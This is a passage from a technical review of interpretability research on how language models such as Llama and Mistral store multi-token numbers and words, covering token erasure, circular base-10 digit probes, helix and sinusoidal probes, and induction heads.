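*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how a model starts and trains, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, so the differences between them are very unlikely to be lost completely. In a test of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same vector in any layer. But the vectors can differ very little, and if later layers do not respond to such a small difference, the information is lost for practical purposes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The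 paper also gives an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the vectors at every position, so it does not show that anyone can read the earlier tokens from the last vector alone.

Re-encoding has more direct support. After merging, the vector may identify the word "northeastern", and the model can work out the spelling from the word when writing it. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 7B could write out most multi-token words from a single vector, taken from the layers where erasure occurs. A linear probe would have trouble reading the earlier tokens from such a vector. Llama 2 splits the word as n|ort|he|astern, and the probe for the previous token needs a signal for "he" that is the same in every word. If only the word's identity implies "he", the probe has to learn each word separately. It had little chance to do so, because at least half of the test sequences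 never occurred in its training text.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found that last-token vectors in Llama 2 7B contain information about spelling that is hard to use in its raw form. After they multiplied the vectors by the weights of attention heads that copy tokens, sums such as coding − code + dance led to "dancing" more reliably. Using the weights of heads that copy meanings raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% to 80%.

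A probe can also fail because other differences between texts hide the information. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) showed this with digits in models that use one digit per token. In Ouro 1.4B, which runs the same layers up to four times, an ordinary probe identified a digit perfectly at its own position. One token later, the probe was right about half the time, and only early in the computation. Three or more tokens later, it did no better than chance.

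Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed only in the last digit of one number, and subtracted the average of the ten vectors from each vector. This removed everything the copies had in common. The same kind of probe now correctly identified the digit at the last token of the prompt between 92% and 97% of the time, compared with 15% to 23% before. The original vectors had therefore contained the digit, but it changed them much less than the wording of the question did. More training data did not solve the problem for the ordinary probe, which reached at most 52% in Qwen 2.5 7B after training on more than 45,000 questions.

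Interference of this kind may contribute to erasure in words. Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on all kinds of tokens, and merging adds information about the whole word to the vector at its last token, which could obscure the separate pieces. They ruled out one simpler version of the problem, that the probes had seen too few of the tested tokens in training, because accuracy on the first and middle tokens of names should then have fallen just as much.

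### Numbers as a hard case

A model loses little by dropping the spelling of "northeastern" as long as it keeps the word, because the word has only one usual spelling. The digits of 48317256 can't be recovered from a word in this way. If the vector at the last token, 56, no longer distinguished 483 from 484, the model could not use that vector to copy the number or add to it. The vector could store the number in some form other than its digits, but that form would have to be different for every eight-digit number. Rough sizes would be enough to tell which of two very different numbers is larger, but not to add them exactly.

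If the representation at 56 kept no information about 483 and 172, that would be evidence that the model doesn't combine the three tokens at that position. The model's arithmetic could still be correct, because later positions can attend to 483 and 172 separately.

No published study appears to have measured token erasure on numbers. When Feucht and colleagues tested names from Wikipedia, they excluded dates, quantities, amounts of money and other kinds of number, because Llama 2 has a token for each digit and they thought it might process such sequences differently. Their test on words included some numbers, because they treated any text between two spaces as a word, which makes 1992 a four-token word in Llama 2. However, they didn't report separate results for numbers. Merin's experiment comes closest, but it looked for a number's last digit at later positions in the text, not for the earlier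 digits at the number's last token.

The published lists of recovered sequences, which show the 50 highest-scoring items for each model on each collection of text, include a few items with digits. Llama 3's Wikipedia list begins with "1992 births" and also has "2015 deaths", "19th-century" and "2 km". Its list from the Pile includes "2.7", "11-117" and "-2-2007-061". Most of these are fixed phrases or codes, and a sequence needed only two occurrences to qualify. "2.7" is the only ordinary number without other text attached, and it is short enough for the model to have learned it as a familiar string. On Llama 2's two lists, the only item with a digit is "0 Women", which looks like the end of one number and the start of the next phrase. Years are common in Wikipedia articles, so their absence from Llama 2's top 50 suggests that it does not treat them like words, but this evidence is slight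 because the method also missed many ordinary words.

The original probes are public, so anyone could use them to run the missing test but would have to allow for two differences between numbers and words. In Llama 2, a probe that detects only that the previous token was a digit can still predict the right digit at least a tenth of the time. Its accuracy can be higher for years, because so many begin with 19 or 20. The test would therefore need to use random numbers and compare the last digit with the digits before it. The probes also reach back only three tokens, so from the end of an eight-digit number in Llama 2, they could test at most half of the digits.

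### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Later work on how models repeat text suggests that they can copy a number without first assembling it. Models copy from earlier text with induction heads, which are attention heads that find what followed the last time the same text appeared. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning. When Llama 2 is about to repeat "windowpane", which it receives as window|p|ane, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

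The researchers identified concept heads with activation patching. They gave the model random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens again, so the name should come next. They copied one head's output at the position just before the name was due into a run where the first half of the text was different. Then they measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token. A head that affects a token two places ahead must carry information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

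With its strongest token heads disabled, Llama 2 could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling its strongest concept heads instead made it worse at translation and synonyms, but not at exact copying. It could copy lists of English words with either type disabled. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 began to paraphrase a passage it was supposed to repeat, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same purpose.

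These experiments did not test numbers separately, but a long number is more like the random tokens than the names, because the chunk 483 is almost no help in predicting whether 172 will follow. In all four models, the largest effect of any head on the second of two random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. Exact repetition of 48317256 therefore probably depends on token heads, which would copy 483, 172 and 56 one after another from their own positions. If so, a model could repeat the number perfectly even if the vector at 56 had lost the first two chunks, so perfect repetition would not be evidence that the model had combined the chunks into one representation. A familiar number such as 1945 might also be copied as a unit, as a word can.

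Disabling the token heads and asking the model to repeat random numbers would test this. If the model failed completely, that would suggest the concept heads carry little information about a number. If it wrote a different number of about the same size, they would seem to carry the size but not the exact digits.

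## Reading a number digit by digit with circular base-10 probes

Levy and Geva (NAACL 2025) found that the vector at the last token of a number still encodes the earlier digits, at least in two models and for numbers up to 2,000. They trained probes to read each decimal digit from that vector, then changed single digits inside Llama 3 8B to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly. The last token of a name, by contrast, seems to lose information about the tokens before it.

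### Errors in a single digit

The researchers started from a pattern in models' mistakes. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals between 0 and 1,000, to Llama 3 8B. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct total is 833, for example, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit.

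GPT-4o rarely fails on sums this short, so Levy and Geva gave it 15 or 20 numbers to add (the paper gives both figures). Most of its errors, too, were multiples of 10. With longer numbers, some were multiples of 100 or 1,000.

Levy and Geva argue that a scalar value representation would not produce such errors, because small inaccuracies in adding overall sizes would put most wrong answers just above or below the right one. In a second test, they asked Llama which of two numbers is larger, using pairs from 0 to 999 that differ in one digit. A model that compared sizes should make far fewer errors on 121 and 921 than on 121 and 122. Llama's error rate was 6% for pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% for the tens digit and 8% for the hundreds digit.

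The comparisons are better evidence of how the model represents the input numbers than the sums are, because comparing two numbers involves no carrying. The units digits of seven numbers can add up to as much as 63, so the model may have to carry anything from 0 to 6 into the tens column. If it carries 3 instead of 4, its answer is wrong by exactly 10, even if it represents every input number perfectly.

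A code without separate digits could also produce these errors. Suppose the model represents a number as a set of waves. A fast wave that repeats every 10 numbers gives the units digit, and slower waves give the approximate size. If only the slow waves are inaccurate, the answer keeps the correct units digit but is off by a multiple of 10. In an experiment in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), removing the slow components from the MLP outputs caused errors of 10, 50 and 100. Removing the fast components from the attention outputs caused errors of less than 6.

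### Placing a digit on a circle

To look inside the model, Levy and Geva used circular probes. These treat the possible digits as equally spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock. In base b, the digit t has the position

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, and 9 is next to 0. Each probe is a matrix P with two rows, which turns a hidden vector h into a point Ph on a flat surface. Training adjusts P to minimize the squared distance between Ph and the correct position, added up over all the training numbers. To read a digit from a new vector, the researchers convert the angle of the point back into a number:

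digit = angle of Ph × b/2π

Every digit place has its own probe in every layer. For 375, the three probes should give these results:

| Digit place | Digit | Angle | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) |
| Tens | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Units | 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) |

A probe gives the right digit if the angle of its output is within 18° of the correct one. For example, if the units probe returns (−0.9, 0.1), the angle is about 174°, which corresponds to 4.8 and rounds to 5.

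The same method can test for the whole value. In base 2000, every number below 2,000 is a single digit, so one probe must map all of them onto one circle. 375 belongs at 67.5° on that circle, and its neighbours are only 0.18° away.

Levy and Geva also tried linear probes, which showed similar trends but were less accurate.

### Accuracy by base

The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number from 1 to 2,000 with no other text and recorded the vector at the number's last token. For each base, they fitted the probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200. They counted a prediction as correct only if every digit was right.

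From layer 3 onward, the base-10 probes read whole numbers with an average accuracy of 91% for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, they read every test number correctly. Accuracy was below about 20% for most other bases and below 1% for base 2000. The base-10 accuracy for single digits must be higher than for whole numbers. If errors in the units, tens and hundreds were independent, 91% accuracy for the whole number would mean about 97% for each digit.

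The probes for other bases serve as a control. For Llama, each probe has 8,192 adjustable weights but trains on only 1,800 numbers, so it could fit those numbers even if the vectors had no useful structure. The probes for base 7 or base 12 have just as many weights and use the same vectors, but they fail on new numbers, so the success in base 10 reflects how the models arrange numbers. Base 5 was an exception, with fairly high accuracy, though well below base 10. This is possibly because models also have a component that repeats every five numbers, which would give the last digit in base 5. Later studies found such a component.

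The failure in base 2000 is less informative, because that probe has to be 200 times as precise as a base-10 probe. It shows that the models do not place the numbers accurately on one large circle, but they could represent the value in another way. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) used a probe that combines waves of many lengths to recover the whole value of nearly every number from 0 to 999 from most models' starting vectors.

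Levy and Geva also tested the probes on the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama, without training them on any number words. Accuracy varied by layer and reached 68.6% (35 of the 51 words) at layer 14. Twenty-seven of the words are compounds such as "twenty-two", where the last token alone doesn't indicate the tens digit. Even if the probes read the other 24 words correctly, they must also have read at least 11 compounds correctly. For those compounds, information about the first word had reached the last token in a form similar to the one Llama uses for numbers written in digits.

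*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives another example of overlap between words and digits. Two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B responded almost identically to numerals such as 17 and words such as "seventeen", with a correlation of 0.96. But their responses followed a number's size rather than its separate digits. One neuron responded most strongly to numbers near 18, and the other's response changed steadily in one direction as numbers grew.

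### What the probes show about assembly

Mistral has one token per digit, so it splits 1,991 of the 2,000 numbers. Llama splits only those from 1,000 up, which is about half. For example, it splits 1375 into 137|5.

Accuracy was especially low before layer 3, which Levy and Geva attribute to the time it takes to combine a number's tokens. Llama 2 combines the tokens of split words at a similar depth.

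The average accuracies are high enough to show that information about the earlier digits reaches the representation being probed. Levy and Geva did not report accuracy separately for single-token and split numbers. But in Llama, if the probes had read all single-token numbers correctly and all split numbers incorrectly, accuracy would have been about 50%. To reach 91%, they must have read at least about 82% of the split numbers correctly. In Mistral, nearly all the test numbers were split, so the 92% average is close to the accuracy on split numbers.

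These results are not directly comparable with the token erasure in names. The digit probes had only ten possible outputs and were trained only on numbers, while the erasure probes could output any token in the vocabulary and were trained on general text.

Being able to read the digits with probes does not show that the model has worked out their place values in advance. In Mistral, the tens digit is always one token before the last number token, and the hundreds digit is always two tokens before it. A vector that records each digit's distance from the last token would therefore pass the same test as one that records its place value.

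In Mistral, the first three tokens of 1375 are also the tokens of 137, and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the vector at 7 must be identical in both cases. If the probes read 1, 3 and 7 there as hundreds, tens and units, they are right for 137 but wrong for 1375, where the same digits are thousands, hundreds and tens. For 1375, each of these digits has to move up one place at the next token. The digits at a token therefore describe the number up to that point, and only the last token has all the digits in their final places.

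The numbers used with Llama are a less thorough test of how the model combines tokens. Every split number has a first chunk between 100 and 200 and a one-digit second chunk, so the first chunk's value is always multiplied by ten. These results don't show whether the digits would still be readable in a number with three chunks, such as 483|172|56.

The probe results also leave open whether Llama uses the same code for split and unsplit numbers. The tens digit is 7 in both 375 and 137|5, but it is in the final token of 375 and in the token before the final one in 137|5. Levy and Geva trained each probe on both kinds of number, so a probe could have learned two separate codes and added them. Training a probe only on numbers below 1,000 and testing it on larger ones would show whether the same code works for both.

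Natural text could make the digits harder to read, because the vectors would also contain information about the surrounding words. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that number probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to natural text.

### Turning a digit by five

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with the same number. They changed the vector at 375 in layer 3, where the probes were already accurate, and let the model finish. If p is the part of the vector h that lies along a probe's two directions, the basic change is

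h′ = h − 2p

This reverses the signs of both coordinates, which moves the point halfway round the circle, or five steps of 36°. The tens digit of 375 moves from 252° to 72°, the position of 2, so the model should answer 325. The researchers repeated this for every number from 0 to 999 and for each digit place.

| Digit turned | Intended answer for 375 | Exactly as intended | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
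| Hundreds | 875 | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 325 | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 370 | 15% | 50% |

Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time. Levy and Geva also moved the vector along a single direction for the number's size, using a method adapted from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. This produced the intended number in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but in at least 85% of cases the model did not write the exact number the change should have produced.

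The "close" column is harder to interpret. Levy and Geva count an answer as close if it misses the target by less than the place value of the changed digit. Applied strictly to the units digit, this would allow only exact answers, so the 50% must include answers that were off by one. For the hundreds digit, an answer can be almost 100 away and still count. A number chosen at random from 0 to 999 would be that close about 19% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for the units digit, so the 47% for the hundreds digit is less impressive than it looks.

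The experiment also needed a much stronger change than the formula suggests. The researchers multiplied the projection by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that the model might represent a number in several ways, and that a stronger signal would make it rely more on the representation they had changed. If the digit circle alone determined the digit, an ordinary half turn should have been enough. Such a large change also produces vectors unlike those the model normally computes, which could explain some of the misses.

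Levy and Geva did not test an equally large change in a random direction. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows why this control can matter. Its probe could read whether a column of a sum receives a carry, but moving the vector along the probe's direction, at one token and in one layer, favoured the corresponding answer no more than moving it equally far in random directions. The exact results of the digit experiment probably don't have this problem, because a random change would rarely turn 375 into exactly 325. The close results for the hundreds digit would be more convincing with the control.

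Levy and Geva suggest that the effect may have been incomplete because the model has other representations of the number, or because some information had left the number's position before layer 3. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* found that, in three-digit addition with the same model, the vector at the prompt's last token did not determine the answer until after layer 16, so the information had probably not reached that token by layer 3. But a copy could already have reached the plus sign, where the change to 375 would not affect it.

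Adding zero also requires no arithmetic, since the model only has to repeat the number. The experiment shows that the digit circles help determine which number the model repeats. It doesn't show whether the model would add 375 and 248 as if the first number were 325.

The most important limit of this intervention for studying how models combine tokens is that every number was a single token. Llama had nothing to combine, and the information about all three digits came from the token's own starting vector. Levy and Geva did not repeat the intervention on Mistral or on larger numbers in Llama. Their evidence that a model uses the digits therefore comes only from single-token numbers, and for numbers split into several tokens they showed only that the digits are present.

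Researchers could test directly whether Mistral uses the assembled copy of a digit by rotating the tens digit from 7 to 2 at the last token of 3|7|5, without changing the vector at the 7 token. If the model answered 325, it would be using the assembled copy. If it still answered 375 while the probes decoded 325, it would probably be using the 7 from its original position. In Llama, the equivalent test would rotate the tens digit at the second token of 137|5.

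Levy and Geva acknowledge that the digit circles may not be the model's only representation of a number. They tested only whole numbers and leave fractions to future work.

### Separate digits or waves of different lengths

Later studies have confirmed that models arrange numbers in circles, but most describe the circles differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, note that Levy and Geva had "limited causal results" and propose that models represent a number as a helix. Their helix combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

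helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where the matrix C converts the nine terms into a hidden vector.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this on sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the vector at its token with the helix for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.21 points at the most effective layer, compared with 8.34 for the actual vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with a similar number of terms. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition, although it did less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. In this experiment, too, every number was a single token.

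A circle that repeats every 100 numbers differs slightly from a circle for the tens digit. On the tens-digit circle, every number from 70 to 79 has the same angle, 252°. On the circle with period 100, each number is 3.6° further along than the one before, so 70 is at 252° and 79 is at 284.4°. But Levy and Geva's probe could read the tens digit from either circle. Turning the circle with period 100 back by 16.2° puts every number within 16.2° of the position of its tens digit, just inside the limit of 18°. Their intervention can't distinguish the two circles either. Half a turn adds 50 on the circle with period 100 and adds 5 to the tens digit on the tens-digit circle, and both change 375 to 325.

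Turning the circle by a smaller angle, such as 7.2°, could distinguish the two accounts. If the code is smooth, this turn is equivalent to adding 2 and should make slightly larger numbers more likely. If the model stores a separate tens digit, the turn is too small to change it. The accounts also differ less than their names suggest, since Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

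In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied the sum that the model computes at the end of a prompt, not the numbers it receives. To answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?", Llama first computes the same kind of sum, in this case 6 + 8. Setting the circles to a different sum changed the model's answers in the expected way on average, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. The effect also varied between prompts, mostly failing for three months after January but working for most targets with seven months after January.

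The same group found that Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 when they copied the internal sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. They suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds place for months, because those sums are always small. A missing hundreds digit and a missing slow wave would both explain an error of exactly 100, so this result does not show which kind of code produces the scattered errors in ordinary sums.

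Levy and Geva's account also implies that a digit has the same circle whatever the other digits are. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* found that this does not hold for answers in the later layers of Llama 3 8B. A direction that correctly changed the tens digit in sums with a given hundreds digit usually failed when the hundreds digit was different, but worked again after a suitable rotation. The directions for the total of the units digits also became less similar between sums with different tens, with their average cosine similarity falling from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. The digits of an input number may still have fixed circles in earlier layers, where Levy and Geva intervened.

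The closest reuse of the original probe is in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, which applied it to a Gemma model with one digit per token. In deeper layers, the vectors formed ten distinct clusters, one for each digit, arranged in a circle. The probes read the digits of the model's answers, so this result supports the idea that the model encodes digits in a circle, but it adds no evidence about how the model combines input digits.

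### Why base 10 might resist noise

Levy and Geva suggest that models store digits because digits tolerate small errors. If a model stores 120 as a single quantity and an operation introduces an error of 1%, the result may be 121. If it stores 1, 2 and 0 separately, a 1% error in each is too small to change any of them, and the model can correct the number by rounding each digit to the nearest whole number.

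This advantage depends on how far apart the positions are. Suppose the errors in reading an angle are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5°. With ten positions on each circle, a digit is wrong only when the error exceeds 18°, so all three digits of a number would be right about 99.9% of the time. With all the numbers from 0 to 999 on one circle, the error would have to stay below 0.18°, and the reading would be right only about 3% of the time. However, the rare mistakes made with separate digits can be large, since an error in the hundreds digit changes the number by at least 100.

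Kantamneni and Tegmark offer a similar explanation for the helix and compare it with people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules. In a preliminary test, they found that GPT-J's linear representation of a number's size was so noisy that adding with it alone would be considerably less accurate.

Levy and Geva attribute the use of base 10 to the training data, in which models often need a number's decimal digits. Resistance to noise doesn't explain it. Binary would require more digits, but it would tolerate even larger errors because the two positions for each digit would be 180° apart.

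In small models trained only on addition, how well a circular probe can read the units digit depends on the type of training. *Convergent Evolution* tested such a probe on the vectors for the tokens 0 to 999. It was right 84% of the time for a model trained to add nine-digit numbers, but 11% of the time, about chance, for one trained to add three-digit numbers. The second model received each number it had to add as one token, so it could learn the sums without arranging the tokens by their last digit.

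## Reading every chunk of a long number from its last token

Levy and Geva's probes read digits from the last token of numbers up to 2,000, which Llama 3 splits into two chunks at most. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tried the same with numbers of up to eighteen digits in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, later retitled *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. Their test is the most direct so far of whether the vector at the last number token can hold a long number. In a small Llama model, that vector could hold numbers of up to about three chunks.

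### A probe made of waves

The experiment uses a sinusoidal probe, which Kadlčík and colleagues designed to read a number between 0 and 999 from its token's starting vector. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for each possible answer. Since a model has only one starting vector for each number, a classifier trained without the vector for 172 has no way to recognize it. The sinusoidal probe avoids this problem by calculating the weights for every number from the same set of waves.

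For a hidden vector x, the probe gives each candidate n from 0 to 999 a score:

score(n) = (A s(n)) · (B x)

s(n) = (sin ω₁n, cos ω₁n, sin ω₂n, cos ω₂n, …)

Each entry of s(n) is a wave over the numbers from 0 to 999, with a frequency ω fixed in advance. The matrix B reduces the hidden vector to a small number of features (100 in the original version), and A mixes the waves so that the probe can compare them with those features. Training adjusts both matrices. The probe's answer is the candidate with the highest score. Because s(n) follows a formula, the probe can score 172 even if 172 was not in its training data.

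A simplified case shows how the waves pick out one number. Suppose there are only three frequencies, with waves that repeat every 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers, and the hidden vector matches 172 perfectly. With equal weights, each frequency contributes cos(2π(n − 172)/T) to the score, where T is the period:

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
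| 173 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 182 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 672 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the fastest wave clearly separates 172 from 173, and only the slowest separates 172 from 672. Each pair of sine and cosine waves is a circle like those in the circular digit probes, but the sinusoidal probe adds up the evidence from many circles before choosing a number, while the circular probes decide each digit separately.

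Kadlčík and colleagues compared this probe with three others, which were designed to detect numbers encoded on a linear scale, on a logarithmic scale or as binary digits. The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate across models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers gave it random vectors or shuffled which number each real vector was paired with, so its success depends on how the models arrange numbers.

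Štefánik and colleagues then applied the probe to vectors inside the models, starting with numbers that fit in one token. In texts such as recipes, dated documents and medical codes, it decoded more than 90% of the numbers correctly in most of the layers and models they tested. They also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out. For the middle layers, these probes were 95% to 100% accurate in three models, which suggests that the models represent a number in much the same way from layer to layer.

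### Numbers of up to eighteen digits

For the longer numbers, the researchers took BBC news articles published after the models' training data ended and replaced the numbers in them with others of two to six tokens, ranging from 10³ to 10¹⁸. They then tried to read every chunk of each number from the vector at its last token. The published results are for Llama 3.2 1B, which groups digits in threes from the left, like the larger Llama 3 models.

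The model cannot have memorized these articles with the new numbers in them, and one chunk of an arbitrary number barely helps in guessing another. So if the vector at the last token contains an earlier chunk, attention must have moved it there. A probe guessing at random among the thousand possible values would be right about 0.1% of the time.

The sinusoidal probe identified the second-to-last chunk with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth chunk before the last, which is the first chunk of a six-token number.

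In the running example, 483|172|56, the chunk 172 should therefore almost always be readable from the vector at 56. The chunk 483 is two steps back, which is still within the range where Štefánik and colleagues describe the storage as accurate. The vector at 56 would then contain all eight digits. This is good evidence against the idea that each chunk stays only at its own position, at least in this model.

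The probe would do worse on a longer number. Llama splits 48,317,256,190,433,728 into 483|172|561|904|337|28. At the last token, the probe should read 337 easily and almost never read 483. The hardest chunk to recover is therefore the one that determines the number's size, since 483 contributes more than 48 quadrillion and 337 contributes only 33,700.

The last token may still hold some information about the first chunk despite the near-zero score, because only an exact answer counts as correct. A probe that always answered 480 for 483 would score zero, even though 480 is within 1% of the correct value.

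Lack of space in the vector probably doesn't explain the drop. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers below 100 has nine terms. Even if a three-digit chunk needed twice as many, six chunks would take up about 108 of the 2,048 dimensions in Llama 3.2 1B's vectors.

Distance is a more plausible reason. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments on words, information from tokens further back usually needed more layers to reach the last token, and Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers. Štefánik and colleagues do not state which layer they probed. If it was an early one, information from the most distant chunks may not have reached the last token yet. Numbers above a billion are also uncommon in ordinary text, so the model has had less training in combining their chunks.

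The probe may also have had fewer training examples of distant chunks. Every number in the experiment has a chunk just before the last one, but only six-token numbers have a chunk five places before the last. If all lengths were equally common, the probe would have had five times as many examples of the nearest chunk as of the most distant one.

### A general tool that read much less

To find out whether models also store earlier words in this way, the researchers needed another tool, because words have no numerical values for the sinusoidal probe to read. They chose TunedLens, a method that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed to show how a model's prediction of the next token takes shape from layer to layer. At each layer it computes

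prediction = output step(M h + c)

where h is the hidden vector and the output step is the one the model itself uses to turn its final vector into token probabilities. Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix M and the offset c to make this prediction match the model's final output as closely as possible. The simpler logit lens leaves out M and c, so it can misread layers that represent information differently from the last one.

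Štefánik and colleagues limited TunedLens to 1,000 word tokens, those ranked 2,000th to 3,000th by frequency in their articles, to match the thousand possible number chunks. TunedLens also recovered earlier word tokens, so this storage is not unique to numbers, but they concluded that it is more common and more accurate for numbers.

Štefánik and colleagues also used TunedLens on the numbers themselves, and it did far worse than the sinusoidal probe. They concluded that TunedLens is poor at reading numbers, although its result alone would suggest that Llama stores much less of a long number at the last token than the sinusoidal probe found there.

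That is the better interpretation for the nearest chunks, because a probe can't correctly name arbitrary chunks 99% of the time unless the vector contains them, whereas a tool can fail for many reasons. TunedLens may fail because its training teaches it to look for the next token. After 56, the next token in a news article is likely to be a word such as "people", so this training doesn't teach it to find 483.

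Štefánik and colleagues do not say whether they retrained TunedLens to name earlier tokens. If they did, its failure is more surprising. The sinusoidal probe scores each candidate with a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and a retrained TunedLens could in principle produce the same ranking. But it would lack the probe's built-in waves and might need many more examples to learn the same pattern.

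The disagreement also weakens the conclusion that models store numbers more accurately than words, because that conclusion rests on comparing the sinusoidal probe on numbers with TunedLens on words. Changing the tool made a large difference for numbers, so a probe better suited to words might find more words too.

### Kept chunks and erased word pieces

The 99% result looks like the opposite of token erasure, in which the last token of a word or name loses information about the tokens before it. But the experiments differ in almost every respect:

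| | Chunk recovery | Token erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Štefánik and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
| Models | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Tokens to recover | Chunks of long numbers | Pieces of words and names |
| Possible answers | 1,000 | About 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Probe | Sinusoidal | Linear, with separate weights for every token |
| Training text | News articles with inserted numbers | General text |
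| Layers | Not stated | All |

The difference in probes alone could explain much of the contrast. For Llama 3 8B, each of Feucht and colleagues' probes has more than 500 million weights (about 128,000 tokens times 4,096 vector entries) and was trained on 428,000 tokens of text. The sinusoidal probe, with 100 features, has only about 205,000 weights when reading a vector from Llama 3.2 1B, and all its training examples are numbers. The larger probe might therefore fail on number chunks as well, even if the vector contains them.

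Erasure is also a change between layers. Feucht and colleagues found that accuracy started high and fell steeply by about layer 10. A single accuracy figure from an unstated layer can't show whether accuracy for number chunks falls in the same way.

*Convergent Evolution* reports an experiment whose models include Llama 3 8B, one of those in which Feucht and colleagues found erasure. The experiment used numbers up to 999,999 and trained linear probes on the last token's vector in the middle of the model. Each probe was trained to predict the number's remainder after division by a given amount. For division by 1,000, where the remainder is the last three digits, the probe scored 92.1% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

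This score is weak evidence about earlier chunks. In a six-digit number such as 483|172, the last three digits are the last chunk, and 90% of the numbers in this range have six digits. The probe could therefore score about 90% without any information from the first token.

But the score does show that the last chunk is still readable halfway through the model. By that depth, Feucht and colleagues' probes could not reliably identify the last token of a word, even when reading from that token. This suggests that Llama 3 8B keeps exact information about numbers that it loses or re-encodes for words. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because one probe was trained only on numbers and the other on general text.

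The same experiment gives better evidence about earlier tokens in GPT-2, which splits numbers irregularly and can put the last three digits in different tokens. For example, when 2251 is split as 225|1, the remainder after division by 1,000 is 251, and its first two digits are in the first token. The probe scored 98.1% for the smallest GPT-2 and 99.0% for GPT-2 XL. Division by 10,000 would be a similar test for the Llama models, because the remainder for 483|172 is 3,172, which includes a digit from the first chunk. *Convergent Evolution* mentions success with this division but gives no figures.

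Division by 7 also tests the whole number, since the remainder depends on every chunk, and the probes did no better than chance. But the probe for Llama 3 8B fails even when the number is a single token, so the failure on longer numbers doesn't show that the first chunk is missing.

The results on numbers and words are therefore compatible. Models may keep number chunks but drop word pieces because only a word can stand in for its tokens. The results could also differ because the probes did, and no experiment has yet separated the two explanations. Doing so would require using the same kind of probe, with the same number of possible answers, on both numbers and words at every layer of one model. If number chunks stayed readable while word pieces faded, the difference would come from the model rather than the probes.

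### From stored chunks to place values

Even a vector that contains every chunk may not represent the number's value. The probes identify a chunk by its distance from the last token, and this does not determine its place value:

| Number | Chunks | Contribution of 172 | Thousands digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,831,725 | 483, 172, 5 | 1,720 | 1 |
| 48,317,256 | 483, 172, 56 | 17,200 | 7 |
| 483,172,561 | 483, 172, 561 | 172,000 | 2 |

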